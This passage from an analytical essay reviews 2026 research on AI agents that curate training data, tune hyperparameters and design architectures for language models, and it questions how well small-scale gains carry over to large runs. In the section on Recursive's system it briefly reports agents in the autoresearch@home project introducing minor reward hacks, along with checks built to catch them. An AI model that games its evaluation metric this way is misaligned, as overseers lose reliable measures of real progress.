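| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 | 0.2053 | 0.1959 | 0.2009 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 | 0.2364 | 0.2372 | 0.2389 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 | 0.2609 | 0.2647 | 0.2727 |

The paper reports that AutoData has the best bits per byte at every size from 125 million to 897 million parameters, and that the improvement is statistically significant. But AutoData leads at every size only when counting the better of its two recipes at each one. The recipe for CORE does worse than random selection at 125 million, and the recipe for bits per byte does worse at 897 million, so neither recipe chosen in advance would have been best at all four sizes. At 1.3 billion parameters, random selection has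 a slightly better mean than either recipe, though the paper describes their performance as similar.

The gains are also small. The largest improvement over random selection is 0.0015 bits per byte, at 537 million parameters. Judging by how quickly bits per byte falls from one model size to the next, that is equivalent to about 4% of the training compute, which is below Reflection AI's 5% threshold for noise. At 1.3 billion parameters, the agent's recipes do worse than random selection, by the equivalent of about 3% of the compute.

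The CORE results are more favourable at the largest size, where both recipes have higher means than random selection. But the better recipe's mean is 0.0118 above that of random selection, and the standard deviations are 0.0128 for the recipe and 0.0058 for random selection. The scores from Karpathy's seven identical runs differed by more than 0.0118. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that none of the CORE gains are statistically significant.

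The paper also claims that AutoData outperforms human-designed methods. It beat the three that were tested (a quality classifier, a perplexity filter and RegMix) on bits per byte, but all three did worse than random selection at every size, so beating them is weak evidence that AutoData is good. They may have done poorly because the corpus was already well curated, and RegMix had only 128 proxy runs for 24 topics. The test text also came from ClimbMix, which probably helps random selection, since a random sample resembles the rest of the corpus more closely than a filtered one does.

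Switching to ClimbMix cut nanochat's training time by 27%, while 1,200 attempts to choose better documents within ClimbMix produced no reliable gain at the largest size tested. For a trainer with a limited budget, these results suggest looking for a better corpus before refining the selection of documents within it.

### Agents with a terminal and ten attempts

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, let ordinary coding agents inspect the data, write any program they liked and submit the resulting dataset for training. In the main task, the agents chose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The training settings and the eight benchmarks stayed fixed, and software rejected any dataset that overlapped with the test questions. An agent had ten attempts per session and saw its scores after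 each one, and the best of the ten counted as its result.

Fine-tuning on all 665,000 examples raised the average score from 28.8 to 37.1. Ten random selections of 10,000 examples averaged 31.9, and the best reached 32.5. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 33.7 over three sessions, the same score as 100,000 random examples. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 averaged 33.3, 33.2 and 32.8. Two published methods designed for this kind of task scored 33.3 and 33.2. LESS, a more general method, reached 33.6 with about as much compute as ten agent attempts. The best agent was therefore about as good as the best human method, although some of the agent's score may come from adapting to the eight benchmarks it could see.

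The agents rarely made errors that crashed an attempt (fewer than ten in more than 500), but they explored little. In one of Claude's sessions, the first attempt balanced the sources, added more images containing text, and scored 33.06. Eight of the other nine attempts only changed the proportions of the sources again, and the session ended at 33.74. Scores from random selections have a standard deviation of 0.3, so some of these small changes in score may be due to chance.

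Giving the agent a list of strategies or research papers to consult did not raise its best score. Kang and colleagues then required the agent to adapt a published method in every attempt, and the share of attempts using a new kind of approach rose from 27% to 67%. The best session under this rule reached a score of 34.9. Its program kept examples on which the model had a high loss, but dropped those with the very highest loss as probably faulty.

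The best session scored 34.9, which beats published methods that used ten times as many examples and scored 34.1 and 34.5. The paper emphasises this comparison, but the three sessions averaged 34.0 and the lowest scored 32.6. Another rule made the agent write down evidence and a hypothesis before each change. Its notes then looked much more rigorous, but the average score fell to 32.9.

The agent had a clearer win in a smaller pre-training experiment. The task was to filter a pool of captioned images for CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text. Claude's selection scored 0.166, against 0.147 for the best published filter and 0.134 for the whole pool. Removing data helped a lot, which suggests that the pool contained much poor material. An agent has more to gain from such a pool than from ClimbMix.

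### Writing a recipe without trying it

Training a model after every attempt becomes expensive as models grow. In *DataChef*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write a complete data recipe without feedback from such training runs. The model receives a description of a benchmark and a set of public datasets, usually 8 to 15, and writes a program that selects, converts and filters examples for fine-tuning. The program can also call a language model to generate new examples.

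DataChef learned this through reinforcement learning on 25 benchmarks and many variations of them. Training a model on every recipe would have been too slow, so another language model graded a sample of each recipe's output. An example scored 0 if it was incomplete, badly formatted or wrong, 0.4 if it was valid but did not suit the task, and 1 if it passed every check. On six benchmarks kept out of training, these grades had an average correlation of 0.59 with the scores of models trained on the data. They are useful for discarding bad recipes but not precise enough to find the best one.

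In the paper's most striking result, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, scored 66.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition after training with a DataChef recipe. The version that Qwen's developers post-trained scored 33.3%. To get this recipe, DataChef wrote 32 candidates, the grader picked the top eight, and a human expert chose one of these after checking the format, the context given with each question and the logic of the program. With a recipe drawn at random from those that ran successfully, the model scored 30.0%.

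The base model scored 20.0% without any fine-tuning, so the random recipe did help. But training on the best individual dataset, cleaned up by hand, gave 39.6%. Chen and colleagues scale their averages so that the best single dataset scores 100. On this scale, DataChef's random recipes averaged 89.3 on three benchmarks from familiar fields and 75.4 on three from unfamiliar ones. Gemini 3 Pro, with no special training, got 91.2 and 76.6. Finding the best dataset requires training on each one, and the average dataset scored about 65, so a DataChef recipe still does much better on average than a dataset picked at random.

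Some of the gain may also be distillation, because the recipes can use another model's writing as training data.

### Form and content

Agents handle the form of training data well. They write working programs, convert datasets to the format a test requires and remove documents of unusual length. They also keep the data varied. In AutoData, all three models rarely applied a hard cut-off to a quality score, and mostly selected documents through noisy contests between them or quotas for each category.

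They are much worse at ensuring that the content is correct. Neither of AutoData's winning recipes uses any information about whether a document is true. Meng and colleagues did test such information on a subset of 4.5 million documents, using Gemini 3 Flash to count factual errors, reasoning steps and invalid steps. A search that used only these counts reached 0.95021 bits per byte, while searches using features that take less compute to produce reached between 0.95037 and 0.95043. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that the counts are useful. But the difference is about 0.0002, and results from random selection alone varied by 0.0008. A search using all the features did slightly worse than any of the others. The experiment is too noisy to show whether removing errors helps.

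DataChef's grader checks for wrong answers by solving each question itself, so it will miss mistakes that it would also make. Its grades also contributed little to the training. When Chen and colleagues trained a smaller version of DataChef with a fixed reward for any recipe that produced valid data, instead of the grades, the average grade of its recipes fell only from 63.2 to 62.7 in familiar fields and from 46.8 to 44.1 in unfamiliar ones.

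In another experiment by Kang and colleagues, the agent had to study the model's wrong answers, have an outside model rewrite training examples to address them, and verify the results. After ten attempts, the average score was 34.1 when the outside model was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, 33.4 with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and 32.8 with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Simple rewriting by template gave 32.6. Much of the benefit therefore depended on the outside model, and the agent's checks did not make up for a weak one.

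The scores that guide these searches give an agent little reason to look for errors in the data. A false date is about as easy to predict as a true one, and a proxy with 125 million parameters memorises few dates. Yang's fine-tuning on worked answers succeeded even though about half of them were wrong. A much larger successor can memorise far more of its training text, so it could repeat errors that had no visible effect on the proxy.

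## Choosing the architecture, optimiser and hyperparameters

Once the data is ready, the trainer has to choose a network and decide how it should learn. These choices involve many settings. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 in a small version of nanochat, the training program whose leaderboard showed the value of better data. Four determine the network's shape, including the number of layers and how much of the preceding text each layer can use. Two set the batch size, in total and per processor. Four are learning rates for different groups of parameters, and one is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters towards zero. The last three control how the learning rate rises at the start of training and falls at the end.

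Trying five values of each setting in every combination would take about 6 billion runs. The settings also interact. With a fixed amount of text, halving the batch size doubles the number of updates, but each update is noisier and may need a lower learning rate. A larger network learns more from each token but processes fewer tokens in a fixed time.

The trainer also has to choose an optimiser. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, tracks the recent corrections to each parameter and scales them so that all parameters move by similar amounts. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the update across its directions. nanochat uses Muon for the matrices and AdamW for the rest.

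### How experts choose

After tuning a recipe on small models, experts need a way to carry its settings over to a large one. One way is to fit a rule, as Reflection AI did for Beam's learning rate. The simplest version assumes that the best learning rate η falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

η = kN^(−a)

Suppose small trials find that the best rate is 0.004 at 100 million parameters and 0.002 at 800 million. The rate halves when the model grows eightfold, so a = 1/3. For a model another 64 times larger, the rule gives 0.002/4 = 0.0005. A real fit uses many more trials and, as with Beam, more variables.

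Teams can fit a similar rule for the batch size. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, so training needs fewer updates. Beyond some size, the estimate is already good and extra text adds little.

The alternative is to define the network so that the best settings stay the same as it grows. Consider one unit in a layer of width n, whose output is the sum

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

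AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η. These changes tend to push the layer's output h in the same direction, so one update changes h by an amount proportional to ηn, where n is the layer's width. If the layer becomes 16 times wider and η stays the same, each update changes the output 16 times as much, and training may become unstable. Dividing the learning rate by the same factor prevents this, so a rate of 0.008 at width 256 becomes 0.0005 at width 4,096. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out a full set of such rules, called the maximal update parametrisation or µP, which also covers the initial weights and the output layer. Changes in depth, batch size and length of training need further rules.

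### Automated search before language models

Researchers automated parts of this work long before language models could write code, under the name automated machine learning (AutoML). In Bayesian optimisation, a program fits a statistical model to the trials so far. The model predicts a range of possible losses L(x) for any untried settings x, and the program next tries the settings with the highest expected improvement,

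EI(x) = E[max(0, L* − L(x))]

where L* is the lowest loss so far. This favours settings that look good, but also settings about which the model is very uncertain. A popular variant, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), divides past trials into the best few and the rest, and tries values that are much more common among the best. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, draws trials from a bell-shaped distribution and then moves and reshapes it towards those that did well.

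Neural architecture search does the same for the design of the network. In 2017, Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning to train a program that designed networks about as good as those of human experts. It tried 12,800 designs, using 800 processors at once. Later methods need much less computation. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes the two main approaches. One trains a single large network that contains all the candidates as parts, and the other keeps a population of candidates that a program mutates and selects from.

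Much simpler methods were often nearly as good. If a program picks n settings at random, the chance that at least one is among the best 5% of all the possibilities is

1 − 0.95^n

which is about 95% for n = 60, however many settings there are. Random search therefore does well whenever the best 5% of the options are all good, and that depends on the person who drew up the options.

In experiments by Jeong and colleagues, the set of possible designs mattered more than the search method. Random search over 1,000 networks from one set reached an error rate of 69.1% on an image-recognition task. In another set, which a language model had built for the task, random search over only 160 networks reached 11.3%. The language model had built that set around a network whose error was already 11.2%, so the low error came from the set and the search added nothing. Across six tasks, random search and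 an evolutionary algorithm each did better on three. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports a similar result for programs that search for better mathematical bounds, where the range of possible programs mattered far more than the search method.

Until recently, people always designed the options. An agent that can edit the training code doesn't need a list of them, because it can change anything a programmer could.

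### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, a small project in which an agent does exactly this. It has three files. One prepares the data, and nobody changes it. The second, about 630 lines long, contains the network, the optimiser and the training loop. The third holds a person's instructions to the agent. The process has five steps:

1. **Set up.** The agent reads the files, checks that the data exists, starts a log and runs the unmodified code to get a baseline, as the website VibeCodeHQ describes.
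2. **Edit.** The agent changes the training file in any way it likes.
3. **Run.** The program trains a model for five minutes on one processor. The default model has about 50 million parameters.
4. **Keep or revert.** If bits per byte on held-out text fall, the edited file becomes the new baseline. Otherwise the agent restores the old one.
5. **Repeat.** The agent continues until someone stops it.

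The time limit equally rewards changes that help the model learn more from each token and changes that let it process more tokens. It also favours settings that suit a five-minute run on that particular processor.

In an early session, the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. According to Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, the changes included halving the batch size, lowering the learning rate over a longer part of training, and shortening the stretch of text available to most layers. Almost all of the 15 changes were new values for existing settings.

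Karpathy then left an agent running for two days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model, so Karpathy tested the changes on a 24-layer one. The time to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 (Latent Space, *Autoresearch*, 2026). That is a compute multiplier of about 1.12, measured in time on the same machine. The earlier switch to ClimbMix had a multiplier of about 1.37.

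The test on a larger model matters because a search that keeps every apparent improvement will also keep some changes that only seemed to help by chance. The 24-layer model was not used in the search, so luck in the small runs is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Latent Space quotes a user who found that GPT-5.4 did not follow the instruction to loop forever, while Claude Opus 4.6 ran 118 experiments over more than 12 hours.

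### Agents against classical optimisers

When critics said autoresearch only rediscovered AutoML, Karpathy replied that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison" with a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments.

Ferreira and colleagues tested this on Karpathy's own task. They gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training time on one processor, in five-minute trials, and ran each search with three seeds. The classical methods could change only the 14 settings, within ranges the researchers chose. Some agents had the same restriction, and others could rewrite the training file. The starting recipe scored about 0.991 bits per byte.

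| Method | Free to change | Lowest bits per byte | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with help from Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | All the training code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
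| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All the training code | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

The best agent and the best classical method were level, although the paper concludes that agents do not close the gap to the classical methods, even with frontier models. Opus 4.6 was 0.0002 behind TPE, about a tenth of the standard deviation between repeats, and its average was better than CMA-ES's. The comparison favours the agents by ignoring the compute used to run the language models, but it also handicaps them, because they could not look up papers or use other tools.

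Random search did badly here, despite its good record elsewhere. The ranges were wide, and more than half of its trials needed more memory than the processor had.

The agent that could change only the 14 settings hardly improved on the starting recipe. It almost never ran out of memory, but it explored little. Its average step between trials was about a seventh the size of TPE's. Kang and colleagues also found that agents choosing training data explored little.

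The best result came from a combination that Ferreira and colleagues call Centaur. CMA-ES runs the search, but on 30% of trials a language model is given the internal state of CMA-ES and may replace its suggestion. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 133,143 tokens and long-range attention in every layer. The language model changed the batch to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware, and chose short-range attention, which takes less memory. That trial set a new best score for the search. Overall, though, the language model supplied 32% of the trials and 25% of the improvements, so its suggestions improved the score less often than those of CMA-ES. When the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model controlled 80% of the trials, the result was 0.9902, hardly better than the starting recipe.

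Other comparisons have had mixed results. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) tested a language model as an adviser for models trained on tabular data. The adviser seemed to need fewer trials than classical methods, but only because it started from a good default configuration. Its own proposals did not measurably improve results on held-out data. A classical search with the same starting point caught up within a few trials and then overtook it.

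*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) gave both methods the same starting point and found the opposite. A language-model tuner reached 0.9780 bits per byte on its tenth trial, while TPE's best was 0.9808, on its 22nd of 30 trials. This covers only one configuration of one experiment. *ATTUNE* (2026) reports that an agent at Amazon beat Bayesian optimisation and random search at a different goal, improving training speed, with the same number of processor-hours.

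An advantage in the first few trials would be valuable to a trainer, because with a large model there may be time for only a handful. Knowledge of what worked for other people is then more useful than a good search algorithm. TPE had more than 300 trials in the study by Ferreira and colleagues, which was possible only because each took five minutes. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) argues that earlier tuning methods were all designed for trials like these, which take little compute.

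### Recursive's system

Recursive, a company that builds automated research systems, substantially beat Karpathy's results on the same task. Its system, described in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), pursues many lines of experiment at once, combines the promising ones, and checks whether apparent improvements came from luck or reward hacking before counting them as progress.

By June 2026, several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had been improving Karpathy's code in a project called autoresearch@home. Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from the project's best recipe and ran it with ten seeds on one NVIDIA B200 processor. It averaged 0.9372 bits per byte, while Recursive's own recipe reached 0.9109. The community's recipe also needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match Karpathy's original overnight result, so Recursive's multiplier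 is about 1.3 at that level of quality.

The gain of 0.0263 is larger than the 0.017 that Centaur achieved over the starting recipe by changing only the 14 settings. The processors were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that editing the code can produce improvements that tuning cannot. Recursive's recipe combined changes to the architecture, attention, optimiser, weight decay and compiler settings. One of the largest gains came from a richer memory for the most recent text.

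Recursive also started the system from a much weaker recipe, a plain Transformer (the standard design for language models) with the AdamW optimiser. The system improved the score from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, slightly better than the community's recipe. It did 0.0235 bits per byte better when it started from Karpathy's code, so the earlier human work remained valuable even after a long automated search. Recursive notes that the result from the weaker start doesn't prove the system rediscovered the community's techniques independently, because the underlying models may already have learned them.

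### A contest with little left to gain

On recipes that experts have refined for years, agents' improvements are much smaller. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight processors. The first record was 45 minutes. By the time Recursive entered, it was 79.7 seconds, and its system cut this to 77.5, an improvement of 2.8%. (On a third benchmark, which tests low-level processor code, the system raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1 is the estimated limit of the hardware.)

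Earlier AI records were similar in size. *Aster* (2026) reports cutting training time by about 1.7%, from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, entirely through more efficient processor code. It also reports that two other AI systems set records with cuts of 0.9% and 1.3%. These records are still progress since 2025, when Zhao, Magka and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 19 improvements that people had already made (*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*). The best agents recovered less than half of the speed-up.

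A separate track of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds, and contestants may change only the optimiser, the schedules, the initial weights and some hyperparameters. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on this track for two weeks. Both beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and Opus reached 2,930. The agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 processor-hours to reduce the number of steps by 2%.

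A trainer could accept such a search to save 2% of the compute in a large run, as long as the saving carries over to the larger model. For a small run, the search would use far more compute than it saved.

### Specialist agents

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided the work of improving training recipes among several agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent had its own part of the recipe, such as the architecture, optimiser or data, and could read a shared record of what the others had tried. People set up the system but made no decisions during the search. In 1,197 trials on three tasks, the agents found 45 improvements.

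The largest gain was on nanochat, where a 12-layer model's CORE score rose 38.7%, from 0.1618 to 0.2244. An agent noticed that the attention code was using a slow method on some layers and rewrote it so that every layer could use a fast one. Other agents then used the time saved to train on more text.

Much of this gain probably came from extra compute. The agents raised the target ratio of training tokens to parameters from 12 to 130, so the final model trained on almost 11 times as much text. A faster attention method is unlikely to make training 11 times faster, so the starting recipe must have left much of its 90-minute limit unused. This means the 38.7% gain was not measured at equal compute.

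The gains on the other two tasks were smaller. Contestants in Parameter Golf have ten minutes on eight processors to train the best language model they can fit in 16 megabytes. The agents lowered bits per byte on this task from 1.0810 to 1.0722, a 0.81% reduction. They also cut the training time of a small image classifier by 4.59%, partly by skipping checks that only logged progress.

In control experiments on Parameter Golf, the specialists reached 1.0731 after 200 trials with the shared record but only 1.0774 without it. Agents without the record repeated one another's mistakes, and 61.5% of their trials exceeded the evaluation time limit, compared with 19% with the record. A single generalist agent that could read its own past results reached 1.0754.

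### Designing a new architecture

The tasks above all start from a working language model. Jeong and colleagues tested whether an agent can design a network for an unfamiliar task, using 17 small tasks ranging from recognising hand gestures to predicting the results of chess games. In their system, AgentNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes up to 160 networks, sees how each one performs, and picks the best. It divides that network into replaceable parts and writes several alternatives for each. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for the best combination.

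AgentNAS beat all the published methods on 11 tasks. Before the evolutionary search, the network that the language model picked from its own proposals already beat them on 10. The design of the network mattered more than its training settings. On one image task, the first network that Sonnet proposed had an error of 69.6%. Tuning only the training settings reduced this to 57.2%, while changing the network as well reduced it to 11.2%.

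The language model improved its designs quickly and then stalled, but the classical search could still improve them on some tasks. In the main results, the search cut the error on one task from 45.1% to 38.7%, but this was a lucky run. Over ten seeds, the average error fell only from 47.4% to 45.2%. The search gave a statistically significant improvement on three of the six tasks that Jeong and colleagues repeated.

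*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) also finds that architecture matters most, in 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Choices of architecture explained 94% of the differences in score. But the most important choice was which of six existing networks to use for processing the video, so the agents were choosing from a short list. The clear winner was made for video, while the others were made for still images. After 50 experiments, the agents had scored 0.985 and random search 0.965, but the paper gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole project, so it is hard to know how large the agents' advantage was.

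Neither study tested language models. The Transformer is already a very strong starting point for them, so an agent has much less to gain from redesigning it than from replacing a generic image network on an unusual task.

### Tuning, recombination and invention

The changes agents make require different amounts of research skill. Tuning changes the value of an existing setting. Recombination adds a known technique to a recipe where nobody had used it, or makes several known techniques work together. Invention produces a mechanism with no close precedent.

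There is ample evidence that AI agents tune hyperparameters. Most of the changes in autoresearch's early run were tuning. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent on a similar task kept a list of lessons, most of which were preferred values, such as nine layers instead of eight or ten. TPE, a hyperparameter search algorithm, tuned as well as Opus 4.6.

Agents can also recombine techniques, whereas a search over a fixed list of settings can only use techniques that someone has already put on the list. Recursive's recipe is the best example, and the faster attention in Ning and colleagues' study is a simpler one. Agents often propose changes of method unprompted. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) sorted hundreds of ideas from several models into changes of settings and changes of method, and every model produced a substantial number of each.

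The evidence for invention is weak. Ning and colleagues write that their agents combined and transferred known techniques and proposed nothing as structurally novel as the original Transformer. Few human researchers have proposed anything that novel either, so Muon is a fairer comparison. It came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, later used it. None of the agents' changes described here has yet been as influential. The memory mechanism in Recursive's recipe may come closest, but the starting code already contained a simpler version of the idea.

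A trainer may not need to invent much. Most of the speed-up that human contestants achieved in the NanoGPT contest came from ideas in earlier work. A trainer trying to match a published recipe can start by copying it. A trainer that invents little is at a greater disadvantage against a leading laboratory, whose best methods may be unpublished.

The same pattern appears outside neural networks. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) asked agents to improve programs for hard optimisation problems. On a scheduling problem with fairly simple existing solvers, the agents reorganised the search and wrote new solvers that did much better than the human-designed ones. They also improved on EAX, a mature and complex algorithm, but there was no evidence that they had improved its core method. Simple manual changes to its parameters could produce gains too. The recipe for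 a large language model is more like EAX than like the scheduling solvers, because many experts have spent years refining it.

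## Carrying small-scale findings to a large run

Most of the experiments described so far trained small models for minutes or hours. Training a frontier model takes weeks on thousands of processors, so its developers can do it only once or a few times and must choose the recipe from small trials. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of external validity, meaning whether an effect measured in one setting also holds in another. More small trials can measure the effect more precisely, but only larger runs can confirm that it holds for a larger model.

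Small training runs have a mixed record of predicting the results of large ones. DeepSeek's researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But König and colleagues list predictions that failed when the training recipe changed, including scaling laws that held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. Researchers also can't use small models to study an ability that appears only above a certain size.

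### The best settings change with size

*ArchSpace*, a public platform for testing language-model architectures, measured how the best learning rate η and batch size B change with scale. For a network modelled on Qwen3.5, the fitted rules are

η ∝ M^(−0.408) D^(−0.152) and B ∝ M^(−0.047) D^(0.485)

where M is the training computation per token, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens. If both grow tenfold, the learning rate should fall by a factor of 3.6 and the batch size should rise by a factor of 2.7. A trainer that copied the small model's settings would get both wrong.

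The µP rules from the previous section solve part of this problem. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) confirms that under µP the best learning rate stayed the same when a mixture-of-experts network became twice as wide, but it fell slightly as training grew longer. The best rate can also change with model size in different ways for different parts of a network. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the best rate for the part that assigns tokens to experts fell steadily from 0.00076 at 500 million parameters to 0.00049 at 4 billion. The best rate for the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, had no clear trend.

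A trainer can predict the overall learning rate well. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) fitted how the best rate changes as the amount of data grows. Training with the predicted rate took only 2% more compute than training with the true best rate, and finding the predicted rate took less than 20% of the compute of a full-size search.

For other choices, the better option in a small model can be the worse one in a larger model. When text is scarce, a trainer has to decide how many times to repeat it. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that 36 repetitions of Wikipedia-based text gave a lower loss than 24 for a model of 35 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss by 0.139, which is a large difference. Measuring the smaller model more precisely would not have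 revealed this, because the ranking depends on how much each option gains from a larger model, and a trainer needs trials at two or more sizes to see that.

### Small models are hard to tune

Lourie and colleagues argue that small trials often mislead because researchers tune them badly. They trained thousands of models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, choosing the hyperparameters at random. With 4 configurations per size, the best results followed no visible scaling law, and with 16 the law was still too noisy to estimate. The law became clear with 64 configurations, and the estimate was accurate with 256.

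Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Ten random runs therefore have a 56% chance of including a good configuration at the smaller size and a 96% chance at the larger. If a trainer compares two architectures with ten small runs each, one may win only because its random settings happened to be better.

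Small runs take very little compute. If data grows in proportion to parameters, one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

A badly tuned baseline also makes new methods look better than they are. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers. Many earlier studies had used a training recipe from GPT-3 as their baseline, and changing only its learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Some optimisers whose inventors claimed they were twice as fast as AdamW may therefore owe much of that advantage to a poor baseline.

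After careful tuning, the best optimisers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The ranking also changed with the length of training. Muon was best in shorter runs, but two other optimisers overtook it when the models trained on eight times as much text as Chinchilla's ratio recommends.

### Short runs reward a fast start

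Most recipes reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which lowers the loss considerably. A recipe that leads halfway through may therefore be behind by the end. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimisers cross several times as the learning rate fell. An unfinished long run is also a poor substitute for a complete short run. *EvoLM* (2025) found that copies of a model saved after 20 billion and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run were worse than models whose training was planned for those lengths.

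Complete short runs are also only a rough guide to longer ones. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, trained each of 20 architectures twice on molecules written as text, once for five minutes (as in Karpathy's autoresearch) and once for two hours. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.54, which is enough to identify large improvements but not to choose between similar designs.

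Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, tested whether agents' discoveries survive longer training. They adapted Karpathy's task so that agents running Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra pursued nine separate goals, such as reaching a fixed quality with as few tokens as possible. Each search could run up to 100 ten-minute experiments. They then retrained six of the resulting programs, unchanged, for 60 minutes. The table shows each program's final score and how much of the target resource it saved, compared with the reference program, in reaching its own 30-minute quality. AutoScientists and GEAR are systems for organising an agent's experiments, and sequential search changes one program step by step.

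| Goal of the search | System | Saving at 30 minutes | Bits per byte at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference program) | – | – | 0.9295 |
| Less training time | Sequential search | 28.5% | 0.9662 |
| Less training time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | 0.9647 |
| Fewer tokens | GEAR | 43.3% | 0.9478 |
| Fewer tokens | Sequential search | 34.4% | 0.9765 |
| Fewer updates | AutoScientists | 30.1% | 0.9409 |
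| Fewer updates | Sequential search | 39.6% | 0.9365 |

All six programs were well ahead of the reference at 30 minutes but behind it by 60. The four programs built to save time or tokens lost their lead after about 42 to 51 minutes. Much of the problem was the learning rate. In the AutoScientists program for training time, it reached zero after about 24 minutes, so the model stopped learning and scored the same at 60 minutes as at 30. A longer learning-rate schedule might have preserved some of the lead. The test was also harsh because the searches had rewarded reaching a modest quality efficiently, not reaching the lowest final loss.

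The ideas in the programs carried over better than the programs themselves. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of the discoveries from all the earlier searches and let it run a new search with one-hour experiments. The resulting model scored 0.9112 bits per byte, against 0.9295 for a reference model of the same size. With the same training computation, its training loss was 2.544, against 2.617 for the reference model. This comparison doesn't separate the value of the old ideas from the value of searching with longer runs.

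### Curves that cross

A recipe can win a well-tuned, complete trial and still be the wrong choice for a large run. Let C be compute in units of the trial's compute, and suppose that reducible loss is C^(−0.155) for the reference recipe and 0.97·C^(−0.150) for a new one. The new recipe is 3% better in the trial, where C = 1, but its loss falls slightly more slowly as compute grows. The curves cross when

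C^0.005 = 1/0.97

which gives C ≈ 440. Beyond that point the new recipe is worse.

| Compute | Reference's reducible loss | New recipe's reducible loss | New recipe's compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.687 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.486 | 1.05 |
| 440 | 0.389 | 0.389 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.240 | 0.244 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.117 | 0.122 | 0.78 |

Real projects scale up by this much. *ArchSpace*'s standard trials use at most 10^20 arithmetic operations, while training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23, or 6,000 times as many. If the new recipe won a trial at 10^20 operations, its multiplier at Chinchilla's scale would be about 0.92.

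A second trial at ten times the compute would show the new recipe's lead falling from 3.0% to 1.9%. This would suggest that the lead might disappear in a larger run, but the point where the two recipes' curves cross would be uncertain. If noise changed the second figure to 1.6%, the curves would seem to cross at about 130 times the first trial's compute, and if noise changed it to 2.2%, at about 5,100 times.

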